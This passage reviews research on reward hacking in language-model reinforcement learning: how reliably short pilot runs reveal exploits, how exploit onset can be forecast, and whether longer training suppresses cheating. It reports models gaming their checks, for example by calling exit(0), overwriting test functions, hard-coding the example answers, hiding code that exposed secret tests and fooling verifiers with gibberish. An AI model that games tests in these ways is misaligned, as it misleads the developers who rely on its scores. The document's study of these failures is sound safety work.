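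OpenAI's patches stopped the exit(0) and SkipTest exploits from spreading further, and Anthropic went back to an earlier checkpoint. These were sensible decisions, but they also mean nobody knows how common the exploits would have become or whether they would have faded without intervention.

Outside researchers can test released models, but this reveals little about when exploits emerged during training. Højmark and colleagues report that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release and found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In some intermediate submissions, the model hid code that exposed information about the task's secret tests.

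The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares related models from the same company on the same tasks. DeepSeek-V3, which learned mainly from worked examples after pretraining, hacked in 0.6% of cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which started from the same base model and learned through reinforcement learning, hacked in 13.9%. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 showed a similar difference (0.9% and 6.8%), as did Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.8% and 4.6%). The paired models differ in more than reinforcement learning, and the researchers don't rule out ability or training data as the cause. If reinforcement learning is responsible, the extra hacking could have appeared at any point during that training. Testing intermediate checkpoints of R1-Zero on the same benchmark would narrow that down, but only DeepSeek could do this unless it released them.

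## Do short runs understate exploitation?

Short runs understate exploitation if, for a fixed reward and starting model, developers who stop training early measure a lower hack rate, on average, than the full run would have reached. Averaging the results of several short pilot runs would reduce random noise but would not remove this bias.

The claim that short runs understate exploitation is partly true by definition. If a pilot is the first 200 steps of the full run, any exploit that passes the onset threshold in the pilot also passes it in the full run, but one that first passes it at step 900 appears only in the full run. Longer training can therefore add to the list of exploits that passed the threshold at some point, but can't shorten it.

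A longer run can end with a lower hack rate than a shorter one, because a model can stop using an exploit it has learned. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained open models on programming problems whose tests had three known weaknesses. In one run, a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model learned to hack and then stopped hacking.

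Most pilots differ from the full run in more than length. They often use a smaller model, fewer rollouts or a different mix of tasks, and these differences can lead developers to overestimate or underestimate exploitation in the full run. Deng and colleagues found that hacking starts earlier when more rollouts are sampled per task, so it would tend to start later in a pilot with fewer rollouts per task than in the full run.

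A pilot on unusually hard tasks could instead overstate exploitation, because the model might learn an exploit that it would not learn in a full run on an easier mix. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) fine-tuned a small model to make 14 known tricks more common, then trained it on math problems with language models as judges. In 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the set of problems, an exploit took hold in seven of the runs on hard problems and in none of the runs on easy ones.

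### What 51,200 clean rollouts prove

If n independent rollouts contain no exploit, the 95% upper limit on its rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A pilot of 200 steps with 256 rollouts per step has 51,200 rollouts, so the upper limit is about 0.006%, or one rollout in 17,000. A full run of 2,000 steps with 8,192 rollouts per step has 16.4 million. At that upper limit, the policy would use the exploit about 960 times in the full run, or once every two steps, even if training never reinforced it.

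The figure of 960 is three times 320, the ratio of the full run's rollouts to the pilot's. To bring the expected number of exploits below one, the pilot would need three times as many rollouts as the full run. So a small pilot can never guarantee by counting alone that a larger run won't sample an exploit.

Because the policy changes during the pilot, the 0.006% limit applies to a trick's average rate over those 200 steps, not to its baseline rate. Only the first step's 256 rollouts come from the starting model, and they limit the baseline rate to about 1.2%. Lyu and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing 4,000 samples from each starting model before training. If a trick appears in none of a model's samples, its baseline rate in that model is below 0.075%.

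Rollouts of the same task aren't independent evidence about other tasks. If 1% of tasks have a flawed test, the pilot makes only about 512 attempts at them, and the limit on the exploit's rate on those tasks is 0.6%. With 16 rollouts per task, the pilot draws 3,200 tasks, so a flaw that affects one task in 10,000 has only a 27% chance of appearing in the pilot.

The limit also depends on what share of the examples the detector catches. If it catches half, the limit doubles to 0.012%. A count of zero sets no limit for an exploit that nobody searches for.

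On the other hand, 960 samples would not necessarily make the exploit common. That is more than the 234 to 804 rewards that patterns earned before taking over in the main experiments by Lyu and colleagues, but those runs all used 256 rollouts per step. In the two-action model, growth depends on the exploit's share of the batch, and 960 in 16.4 million is a tiny share. In the experiments, every pattern that was the first to take over had a starting rate high enough to earn a reward in at least about 0.75% of rollouts, more than 100 times the pilot's limit. An exploit as rare as the pilot allows would probably need something else, such as a new skill, to make it more common first.

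*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) addresses the similar problem of using a small test to predict how a finished model will behave in a much larger deployment. It estimates how likely each test query is to elicit a behaviour and extrapolates from those estimates. Unlike a finished model, which stays the same however many queries it answers, a policy in training can become more likely to use an exploit each time the exploit earns a reward.

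### Runs that stop before onset

If an exploit has not taken hold by the end of a 300-step run, it might have done so in a longer run, or never. Statisticians call this a censored observation because the run gives only a lower limit on the onset time.

Ignoring censored runs makes exploits seem to emerge earlier than they do. Suppose three runs reach onset at steps 100, 150 and 250, and two others end at step 300 without reaching it. The average of the three known onsets is 167. Even if the other two runs had reached onset immediately after step 300, the average for all five would be 220.

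Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) give the clearest example in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. In their test environment, CHERRL, a judge scores the quality of a response and then adds a hidden bonus of 0.5 if it has one planted feature. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with four such features on two kinds of task.

The team defined onset as the first step at which the bonus had raised the average reward by a set amount and the feature appeared in a set share of the top-scoring responses. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds, from 0.08 to 0.12 for the reward increase and from 15% to 30% for the share, and reported the most common result.

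| Planted feature | Onset on instruction-following tasks | Onset on medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | Step 116 | Step 91 |
| Blessings and warm closing phrases | None | Step 68 |
| Praise for its own answer | Step 478 | Step 460 |
| A fixed three-part format | Step 301 | None |

Three exploits would have appeared if all eight runs had stopped at step 200, four if they had stopped at step 400, and six if they had stopped at step 500. Because the reward and starting model stayed the same throughout each run, this is direct evidence that shorter runs can miss exploits that appear later. However, each combination had only one main run, so chance could have shifted when some of the exploits began.

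Self-praise may have emerged late because rewarding good answers would have tended to make it rarer at first. During the first 60 steps, it was less common in good answers than in poor ones.

For the two features that never took hold, Wang and colleagues conjecture that the model rarely produced them on those tasks and would have needed much longer training to discover them. This is plausible, but they didn't extend the runs to test it. They had a detector for each feature, so they could check their logs to see whether the feature was slowly becoming more common, which would support the conjecture, or hardly appeared at all.

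A run that stops just after an exploit appears can also badly understate how common it will become. On the medical questions, the planted words appeared in 20% of top-scoring responses at step 93, 40% at step 103 and 60% at step 111.

Weaker flaws take longer to show up. Onset moved from step 91 to step 133 when the researchers reduced the bonus for those words from 0.5 to 0.3, and to step 70 when they raised it to 1.0. A 100-step pilot would have shown the exploitation at the two larger bonuses but missed it at the smallest, although all three reward the same behaviour.

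### One verifier in a small run and a large one

Two research groups trained policies against the same faulty verifier, a small fine-tuned model, at very different scales. Huang and colleagues' policy fooled it with single symbols and gibberish after about 450 steps. Lyu and colleagues used it in a 300-step control run, without first making any tricks more common. Only 5 of the 76,800 rollouts used one of the 14 tricks, and none took hold.

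A developer who had treated that control run as a pilot would have approved a verifier that failed in a larger run. Huang's policy had produced about 3.7 million rollouts by the time it was visibly exploiting the verifier.

The verifier's weakness was not hard to exploit once the policy used the tricks often enough. Lyu and colleagues took a set of correct answers, replaced about a quarter of them with tricks, and fine-tuned other copies of their starting model on the result. All three resulting models learned to exploit this verifier within 300 steps on hard problems.

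The comparison is not controlled, because Huang's policy had 7 billion parameters, Lyu's had 1.5 billion, and the two runs used different training problems. But Huang's run also showed no apparent exploitation at step 300, so an identical pilot stopped at that step would not have revealed the exploit either.

Before training, the small model used the tricks only 19 times across 174,760 responses, or about 0.01%. Lyu and colleagues fitted a formula that relates an exploit's starting rate to its onset. If the formula held this far beyond their data, and if the judge accepted every trick, onset would come after roughly 11,000 steps. A 300-step run therefore provides very little evidence about whether such a policy would eventually learn the exploit.

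### Does doubling the length reveal more?

The closest published comparison of short and long runs found little difference. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems where it could overwrite the function that ran the tests. They counted a run as hacking once rollouts that used the exploit outnumbered correct solutions. On their hardest set of problems, all ten runs without a monitor were hacking within 400 steps. On an easier set, which the model could initially solve about half the time, only six of ten were.

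The other four runs might have needed more time, so the researchers continued training on the easier set to step 800. For this exploit, doubling the run length from 400 steps barely changed the hack rate on test problems.

This is useful evidence against a large error, but it covers one exploit and very few runs. If each of four clean runs had a 50% chance of starting to hack in the extra 400 steps, all four would stay clean about 6% of the time, so the experiment can't rule out a moderate chance of late hacking. Even the extended runs had only about 205,000 rollouts each, less than a tenth as many as INTELLECT-3's full run. Wong and colleagues also penalised the policy for moving away from the starting model, which may have helped keep the exploit rare.

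Nobody appears to have published a similar comparison for many production runs, using the same rewards and starting models but stopping some runs early. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* compares finished DeepSeek models with and without extensive reinforcement learning, not pilots with full runs. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, calls the DeepSeek comparison only suggestive.

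### When the starting model matters more than the length

Khalifa and colleagues' arithmetic game offers stronger evidence that, within the length of an ordinary experiment, some exploits appear early or not at all. Six of their eight models trained for more than 450 steps without learning to cheat, but several of the six learned within 100 steps when 1.2% of their fine-tuning examples contained cheating. The starting model mattered far more than a few hundred extra steps. A 200-step pilot would have revealed the exploit in the models that learned it fastest.

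When the team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on only the honest examples, its hack rate stayed near zero for the whole reinforcement learning run, and it solved about 78% of the problems. When the fine-tuning data also included cheating examples, the same model cheated on 96% of problems in its final evaluation.

Models responded differently to the examples. Llama-3.1-8B stayed close to zero, while Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. Yet Llama-3.2-3B reached about 80% after fine-tuning on a smaller set of 2,000 examples, 5% of which contained cheating. A clean pilot is therefore evidence only about the checkpoint it started from, and it may no longer apply if developers change the fine-tuning data even slightly.

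The six clean models might have learned to cheat with more training, since their runs were censored too. In the two models that learned without any examples, cheating took hold as honest performance levelled off. The six clean models may have stayed clean because they were still improving at the game when training ended.

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, had trouble getting models to hack unprompted, even in environments designed for it. The environments include about 750 programming problems and 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own faulty verifier, and a secure verifier provides the gold reward. The problem descriptions contain hints about the flaws, disguised as specifications, logs or error messages. The group trained Qwen 3 models, mainly those with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and varied the mix of exploits, the training settings and the number of attempts the model could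 make.

In one example run, the gap between the faulty verifier's score and the secure verifier's grew about a fifth as fast as the reward. Some of that gap came from honest attempts with bugs that the faulty tests missed, so real hacking grew even more slowly.

The slow rise fits the claim that short runs understate exploitation, because the exploit may have gone on to become dominant in a longer run. It fits equally well with an exploit that would never have become common. The group lacked the resources for runs long enough to tell the difference, and it turned to fine-tuning instead.

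In those experiments, the group trained models on 13 types of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the new types. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25%, while Qwen exploited fewer than 5%. A pilot in which Qwen showed no exploits would therefore be weak evidence that GPT-OSS would show none in a full run.

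### Do more capable models hack sooner?

*Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, an essay from 2025, argues that the main difference between recent models and older systems is how they find exploits. Older systems tried actions more or less at random, so the exploits they found were either simple or took a long time to learn. Recent reasoning models often work out how a task will be scored and then deliberately cheat. The essay suggests that extensive reinforcement learning and greater ability both contribute to this change.

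If models try to exploit rewards from the first step of a run, short pilots are more informative. The essay cites METR's finding that OpenAI's o3 tried some form of reward hacking in 1% to 2% of its attempts at two sets of tasks. A model that began a pilot at that rate would try it in roughly 500 to 1,000 of 51,200 rollouts, and developers could hardly miss this if they knew what to look for.

However, METR tested o3 after most or all of its training, so its result doesn't show how often the model tried to cheat at the start. Attempts to cheat can also fail, and observed successful hacking stayed very rare in the part of o3's training that OpenAI studied. If developers have already fixed the flaws that are quick to find, even a capable model may need a long run to find the rest.

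Golechha and colleagues provide further evidence that capability alone doesn't lead to early hacking. When the prompt described the three weaknesses but told the models not to use them, all four models learned to hack under most of the training settings. In another set of runs, the models learned about the weaknesses only from synthetic documents before reinforcement learning. Both Olmo models, including the one with only 7 billion parameters, then learned to hack in both of their runs, while GPT-OSS 20B and GPT-OSS 120B did not learn to hack in any of theirs. The documents had taught the models about the exploits but had mostly not made the models more inclined to use them.

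So a capable model can start exploiting flaws earlier in training if it is already inclined to look for them and can reach them. A developer can't assume that a new model will do this just because it scores well on other tasks. The essay proposed measuring how often models hack as the amount of reinforcement learning changes, which would show whether the delay before hacking starts shrinks as models improve.

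### What a short run can rule out

A clean pilot rules out more if developers search the individual rollouts than if they look only at the training curves, because an exploit has to become common before it changes a curve. In the main experiments by Lyu and colleagues, 13 runs on hard problems started with a trick that earned reward in at least 0.75% of rollouts. An exploit took hold within 300 steps in 12 of those runs, compared with none of the eight runs that started below that level. Clean curves from a similar run are therefore good evidence against an exploit that starts out above roughly 1% of rollouts, works on most tasks and earns reward where honest attempts usually fail.

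Searching every rollout can reveal much rarer exploits, down to a rate of about 0.006% in the 51,200-rollout pilot. This works only if the search can detect the exploit and the pilot includes the tasks and tools that make it possible. Even then, the result describes only how the policy behaved during those 200 steps.

A short pilot run that shows no exploits can't rule out exploits whose rate or payoff changes later, once the policy has learned new skills, repeated its tasks many times or solved most of the tasks it can solve legitimately.

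## Can the onset of an exploit be predicted from a short run?

Researchers can forecast roughly when a known exploit will take over if they have already watched it take over in similar runs, but they can't yet do this for an exploit nobody has identified. The best forecasts come from complete runs of a smaller model, or from a very large number of samples drawn before training begins, rather than from short runs.

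### Two early attempts

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and insulin treatment, and in an Atari game. They gave the agents nine proxy rewards that differed from the true ones. Under five of these, larger neural networks earned less true reward than smaller ones, and in four of those five the drop was abrupt. In one traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed and the real goal was a short average commute. Small networks learned to merge a car from a ramp onto the highway. Larger ones stopped the car on the ramp permanently so that the cars on the highway, which were more numerous, never had to slow down.

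Those abrupt drops appeared as network size changed. Pan and colleagues also varied training time in the Atari game, where the true reward at first rose with the proxy and then declined. Measurements from early in training were little help in predicting exploits, because in most of the environments the proxy and true reward were strongly correlated even at checkpoints from the first 1% of training, including under rewards that the agents later exploited.

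The team concluded that extrapolating trends would not catch every case, and proposed detectors that compare an agent's actions with those of a trusted agent. The detectors scored between 45% and 89%, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect, and each fell below 60% on at least one of five tasks. They also need the finished agent, so they can detect an exploit but not forecast it.

Language models gave smoother results. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, so its score was the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences and used those as proxies. The average gold reward then depended on how far the policy had moved from the starting model:

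gold reward = d × (α − β ln d)

The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The constants α and β are fitted for each proxy. The curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls back to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. Without a penalty on moving away from the starting model, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, so a policy whose gold reward peaked at step 200 would lose all its gains by about step 540.

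The peak is hard to predict from early data because its location depends exponentially on α/β. Increasing the ratio from 3 to 3.3 moves the peak from a distance of 7.4 to 10.

The team made its clearest forecast for a simpler method, best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. They chose a formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results well up to n = 60,000. These formulas forecast the average gold score but not which exploit will lower it, and fitting them requires gold scores from part of the run. Gao and colleagues could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy score, and they warned that the trends might break once models could deliberately manipulate the proxy.

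*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) links how far a policy can safely move to the amount of data used to train the proxy. The achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of preference comparisons in the training data and K is the KL divergence. Moving the policy much further than ln M gains nothing and risks overoptimisation. For the paper's largest dataset, 300,000 comparisons, ln M is about 12.6, before a correction for how well comparisons carry over between prompts. A developer could use this limit to choose a stopping point in advance. However, the result applies to reward models learned from preferences, not to a test suite with a bug, and the experiments used best-of-n and a related reweighting method, not reinforcement learning.

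### Simulating a run in advance

Deng and colleagues define onset as the first step at which at least half of all rollouts hack. Their simulator, SimHack, forecasts onset directly for a training recipe that nobody has run yet.

They first recorded 325 GRPO runs on LeetCode problems, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. The runs contain more than 19.3 million rollouts and took about 9,000 GPU-hours. In 305 of the runs, the model could write its own version of the function that tested its code, much as in Wu and Tang's experiments. In the other 20, it could earn full reward by hard-coding the examples shown in the problem.

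A policy that hacked more often before training could take much longer to reach a 50% hack rate than one that hacked less. The same starting policy also reached 50% at very different steps when the task order, the number of rollouts per task or the learning rate changed. The onset step varied even between repeats of the same recipe, so SimHack forecasts a distribution instead of a single step.

The simulator leaves out the model's weights. For each task it stores three probabilities, which add up to 1: that a rollout is correct, that it hacks, and that it does neither. One simulated step works like this:

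1. Take the tasks that the recipe schedules for this step.
2. Draw an outcome for each rollout at random, using the task's current probabilities.
3. Compare each outcome's reward with the others for the same task, as GRPO does.
4. Use the results to update the probabilities for every task in the pool, including those outside the batch.

The update in the last stage acts on log-odds. Each task has one running offset for correct answers and one for hacking. Both start at zero, and at each step

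new offset = old offset + learning rate × (A × old offset + b)

The sampled outcomes determine A and b. The b term raises or lowers the offset directly, while A strengthens or weakens the change built up so far. The full version also averages the updates over several steps.

Suppose a task starts with 20% correct rollouts, 1% hacks and 79% neither, and only the hacking offset changes. The hack rate is 17% at an offset of 3 and 60% at an offset of 5. Steady growth in the offset therefore produces the same flat start and steep rise as in the two-action model.

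Hacking on one task can also make hacking more likely on others. SimHack learns two short lists of numbers for each task, one describing its effect on other tasks and one describing how it responds to them, because a separate number for every pair of the 992 tasks would mean learning nearly a million. Deng and colleagues choose all the learned numbers to make the outcomes recorded in the reference runs as probable as possible, then keep them fixed. To forecast a new recipe, they sample its starting model on every task to get the initial probabilities, then run the simulation 100 times.

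### How accurate are the simulated onsets?

For the main test, the team fitted the simulator to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, all with one recipe, and used it to forecast the exploit's onset under eight recipes for the 4-billion-parameter model. They then ran each of those recipes ten times to check the forecasts. As a comparison, they used the median onset of five of the real runs to predict the median of the other five. The table gives the average error for each recipe.

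| Recipe | Error of the simulator | Error of five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random order, lower learning rate | 0% | 0% |
| Random order, first version | 13.3% | 16.9% |
| Random order, second version | 13.8% | 27.9% |
| Most-hacked tasks first | 7.9% | 27.4% |
| Most-hacked tasks last | 18.1% | 44.5% |
| Easiest tasks first | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 32 rollouts per task | 19.3% | 40.3% |
| 64 rollouts per task | 8.5% | 22.3% |
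| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% |

The simulator also ranked the recipes well from earliest to latest onset, with a rank correlation of 0.85, compared with 0.67 for the five real runs.

The zeros in the first row probably mean that no run reached 50%. Deng and colleagues record such censored runs as reaching onset at the final step, which makes an exact match easy. Without that recipe, the averages are 12.9% and 26.9%.

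The simulator outperformed real runs partly because of how the team compared them. They split the same ten runs into two halves, so if one half contains the late-onset runs, the other lacks them. A fixed forecast near the middle of all ten would have about half the error of the five-run forecast, and the simulator did about that well. Its forecasts were therefore usefully close to the typical onset, but this doesn't show that simulation is twice as accurate as running the recipe. For the 20th percentile of onset, a cautious estimate of how long a run stays mostly free of hacking, the two methods almost tied, scoring 7.9% and 8.3% on a measure that penalises overestimates more heavily.

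The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, less than three runs of the larger model at 49 GPU-hours each. That figure excludes the sampling needed to estimate the initial probabilities. The team drew 1,024 responses to each of the 992 tasks, or about a million in total, while a typical run of the larger model produced only about 50,000 rollouts. Sampling a response takes less compute than training on one, and the same samples can be reused for many recipes, but a developer with only one recipe to check might do better to run it.

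### What can a developer do with the forecast?

Deng and colleagues used the simulator to compare task orders and picked four that it predicted would delay hacking. In real runs, onset came 96.6% later on average than with four simpler orders, and the model's rate of honest solutions before onset was 4.7% higher in relative terms. One of the simpler orders, easy-to-hard, hastened hacking, so the improvement over a random order may be smaller. The chosen orders delay hacking but don't remove the flaw, so they are enough only if the developer knows how long the run will be.

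Onset also came earlier with more rollouts per task. Going from 16 to 64 rollouts per task quadrupled the rollouts in each step, because the number of tasks per step stayed the same. An exploit could therefore reach 50% in fewer steps even if it needed the same total number of rollouts.

The simulator can also identify the tasks from which hacking spreads most strongly to other tasks. One of the top three was a grid-colouring problem, for which the model's code returned the right answers to three particular inputs and zero for everything else. Wrong solutions that happened to pass the examples were much more common than obvious hard-coding, but hard-coding eventually dominated, so counting suspicious rollouts would have drawn attention to the wrong behaviour.

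SimHack requires a detector for the exploit and reference runs in which the exploit spread. It also assumes that the new recipe uses the same pool of tasks. Its experiments covered only two flaws, with small models that answered without extended reasoning, and most runs lasted a few hundred steps. Its numbers may not carry over to a different exploit, since planted features that earned the same bonus took hold at very different steps in the rubric experiments by Wang and colleagues. If an exploit never appears in the initial samples, the simulator starts it at a small probability that the researchers chose, and the forecast can depend on that choice. If the small model lacks a skill that the exploit needs, its runs can't show how the exploit spreads.

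### Predicting which exploit comes first

A simpler calculation works when several exploits compete in the same run. Before training, Lyu and colleagues measured how often the policy used each of their 14 tricks and how often the judge accepted it. Multiplying these two rates by the number of rollouts per step gives the trick's exposure, the number of rewards it should earn per step at the start. With 256 rollouts per step, a trick that appears in 2% of responses and passes half the time has an exposure of about 2.6.

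In all 12 main runs where an exploit took hold, the trick with the highest exposure took hold first. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted which trick would be first in only six of those runs, and the policy's rate of use alone in two. The onset step, defined as the start of a sustained rise of at least 5 percentage points, was almost exactly inversely proportional to exposure.

The team then recorded predictions before ten further runs. It identified the right exploit in nine, and in all nine the onset fell inside the predicted window. Six of those onsets came early, at 62% to 73% of the central estimate, because the exploits grew faster than in the original runs.

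This fits Deng and colleagues' finding that the initial rate isn't enough. Lyu and colleagues compared tricks within a fixed recipe, and their rule failed on easy problems, where even tricks with exposures as high as 9.4 never took hold.

The calculation also predicts only the first exploit. In three runs that started with two common tricks, the second took hold 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first and had replaced it by step 300. Its initial exposure was at most 1.46, lower than that of any trick that took hold first. Once the first trick made up most of a group, the group's average reward rose to that trick's acceptance rate, and only a trick that the judge accepted more often could score above average. An exploit like this would look harmless in an audit before training, and a pilot that ended after the first trick took hold would miss it.

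### Estimating rates too small to count

Some exploits are too rare to measure by ordinary sampling. EleutherAI tried to estimate their rates with importance sampling, a method that makes a rare event happen more often and then corrects the estimate for the increase.

For a reasoning model, the group made exploits more frequent by writing the start of its reasoning for it. If the model receives an opening that leans towards cheating, it may carry on and cheat. The correction is the probability that the model would have written the opening itself, divided by the probability that the source of the openings would write it:

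estimated rate = average of [exploited (1 or 0) × P(opening | model) / P(opening | source)]

Suppose the source writes a certain opening once in 1,000 attempts and the model would write it once in 10 million. The model is 10,000 times less likely to write it, so each exploit that follows counts as 0.0001 of an exploit. If 20% of completions from such openings are exploits, the estimated rate is one in 50,000. A few dozen completions might be enough to produce this estimate.

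The openings have to be both likely to lead to an exploit and natural for the model. EleutherAI fine-tuned a copy of the model, which it calls a donor, on coding questions paired with exploits, with no reasoning in between. When the donor was then allowed to reason before answering, it still produced exploits about 34% of the time, and its reasoning usually revealed the intention to exploit. Because the fine-tuning had not trained the reasoning directly, the style of that reasoning stayed close to the original model's. Given 100-word openings from the donor, the original model went on to exploit in 18.6% of cases, compared with 0.9% for openings written by Claude Sonnet 4.6.

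To test the estimates, the group used supervised fine-tuning on examples to teach GPT-OSS 20B to exploit flawed verifiers, and saved checkpoints during training. It measured the true rates of other types of exploit by sampling each checkpoint without any opening.

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
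| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |
| 228 | 110% | 61% |

At the first three checkpoints, the estimates were between 60 and nearly 100,000 times too low. They were close to the true rate only when exploits were common enough to count directly, and some late estimates exceeded 100%, which is impossible. A run of 2.5 million rollouts would almost certainly contain no exploits at the first estimated rate, but about 725 at the measured rate.

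The early estimates failed because the model wasn't yet cheating on purpose. Reasoning without words such as "cheat" or "bypass" preceded 62.5% of the exploits at checkpoint 15 but only 16.7% at checkpoint 44. The donor's openings led towards deliberate cheating, so the estimates missed ordinary reasoning that happened to end in exploitative code.

The estimate's trend was more useful than its level. For each exploit type, EleutherAI measured how steeply the estimate rose over the first few checkpoints and used the slope to predict whether the exploit rate would ever exceed 10%. With data up to about checkpoint 14, the slopes perfectly separated the types that exceeded 10% from those that didn't. Slopes from estimates made with openings from a donor of another model family predicted this less well (0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), and those made with Claude's openings did no better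 than chance.

The test had only 16 cases, though, and eight of them came from a control model never trained on exploits. Telling that model apart from one trained to exploit is much easier than predicting which exploits will emerge in a single reinforcement learning run. Only two cases were exploits that stayed below 10% in the model that was learning to exploit.

The method may be most useful for the four types that never appeared in ordinary samples before checkpoint 25. At checkpoint 25, their estimated rate was 0.08% and their measured rate was 0.10%. The estimate had earlier risen to 0.007% at checkpoint 6 and fallen to almost nothing at checkpoint 15, so a developer would need several checkpoints to see a trend. The donor also needs worked examples of the exploit. The probe score from Beigi and colleagues, which gave about 40 steps' warning of sustained hacking, has the same limitation.

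### Smooth forecasts of the score

Developers can predict the score itself much better than they can predict an exploit. Khatri and colleagues fit the pass rate on held-out problems with an S-shaped curve:

pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the compute used so far, R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the pass rate the run approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With B at about 2, as in the ScaleRL recipe, a run has made 80% of its total gain at twice C_mid and 94% at four times C_mid.

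The curve fit for a model with 8 billion parameters used the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, except roughly the first 1,500, where fits were less stable. The pass rate followed the extrapolated curve closely up to 100,000 GPU-hours. Across three repeats of a smaller run, the estimated ceiling varied by only about 0.02.

These forecasts work best near the training distribution. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fitted two curves to runs of 200 steps, then extended the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The curves were the same S-curve and a straight line in the logarithm of compute, which Meta used for its Muse Spark model. Over the first 200 steps, the two were often nearly indistinguishable. Afterwards, a run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while a run that added coding levelled off like the S-curve. Both curves predicted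 mathematics scores well, but their predictions for coding and planning were less reliable. These tests covered less than a doubling of compute, whereas a full run may be ten or more times as long as its pilot.

Even an accurate curve doesn't show how the model gets its score. Cheng and colleagues compared a model's reasoning on 240 questions, with 16 responses to each question before training and 16 after. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the later responses used a strategy that appeared in none of the 16 earlier responses to the same question. On one coding problem, all 16 of the earlier responses compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the 16 later ones used binary search. These strategies were legitimate, and some may have been present before training but too rare to show up in 16 samples. An exploit could replace legitimate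 strategies in the same way while the score kept rising smoothly.

Testing on held-out problems doesn't remove this ambiguity if the same verifier scores them. Most of the mathematics gain in Khatri and colleagues' runs was probably real, since a simple check of the final answer rarely accepts a wrong one. The same curve would be much less convincing evidence of real improvement if a weak judge model had scored the answers.

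A forecast of the score could still help developers notice an exploit once it spreads. In Huang and colleagues' run, for example, a curve fitted to the earlier steps would probably have made the late jump in the verifier's scores stand out. But if an exploit grows slowly from the beginning, the fitted curve already includes its contribution, and the run can match the forecast to the end.

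## Can longer training make reward hacking rarer?

Longer training can also reduce reward hacking, because it makes a model better at the task. A weak model may be able to earn reward on a hard problem only by cheating. With more training it learns to solve the problem, and the exploit loses its advantage because honest solutions earn the same full reward. Some experiments fit this argument. Wu and Tang found that Phi-4-mini kept solving a mix of easy and medium problems honestly but learned to overwrite the tests on harder ones.

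The argument is a good reason to expect an exploit to spread more slowly as the model's skill grows, but a weaker reason to expect it to disappear.

### What makes an exploit decline?

In replicator dynamics, a behaviour becomes more common if its reward is above the policy's average and less common if it is below. Suppose an exploit always passes the verifier, while honest attempts pass with probability s. While the exploit is rare, the policy's average reward is close to s, so the exploit's advantage is about 1 − s. As honest attempts improve, s rises and the advantage shrinks, but it never becomes negative.

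The table shows how much this delays the exploit. The learning rate is set so that the exploit grows from 0.01% to 50% of rollouts in 100 steps if honest attempts always fail.

| Honest success rate | Steps for the exploit to reach 50% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100 |
| 50% | 200 |
| 80% | 500 |
| 95% | 2,000 |
| 99% | 10,000 |
| 100% | Never |

Most runs are shorter than 10,000 steps, so delaying an exploit by that long may be enough in practice. But the policy needs to reach a high success rate on the particular tasks where the exploit works before the exploit takes over. Even a 100% success rate doesn't remove the exploit, and training leaves it at whatever rate it had already reached.

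For an exploit to decline, it has to earn less than honest work. Suppose the verifier catches a share c of the cheating and gives it a score of −P, while the rest passes and earns 1. The exploit then earns 1 − c(1 + P) on average, and it declines if

c × (1 + P) > 1 − s

If honest attempts succeed 80% of the time and caught cheating scores zero, the verifier has to catch more than 20% of the cheating for honest attempts to score higher on average. With a penalty of 1, it has to catch more than 10%. At a 95% success rate, those figures drop to 5% and 2.5%. The same formula applies to an exploit that nobody is trying to catch but that sometimes fails. A trick that works 70% of the time scores higher on average than honest attempts that succeed 50% of the time, but lower once they succeed 90% of the time.

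The best version of the optimistic argument is that the same mediocre verifier may reward cheating early in a run and discourage it later, because the model's honest solutions have improved.

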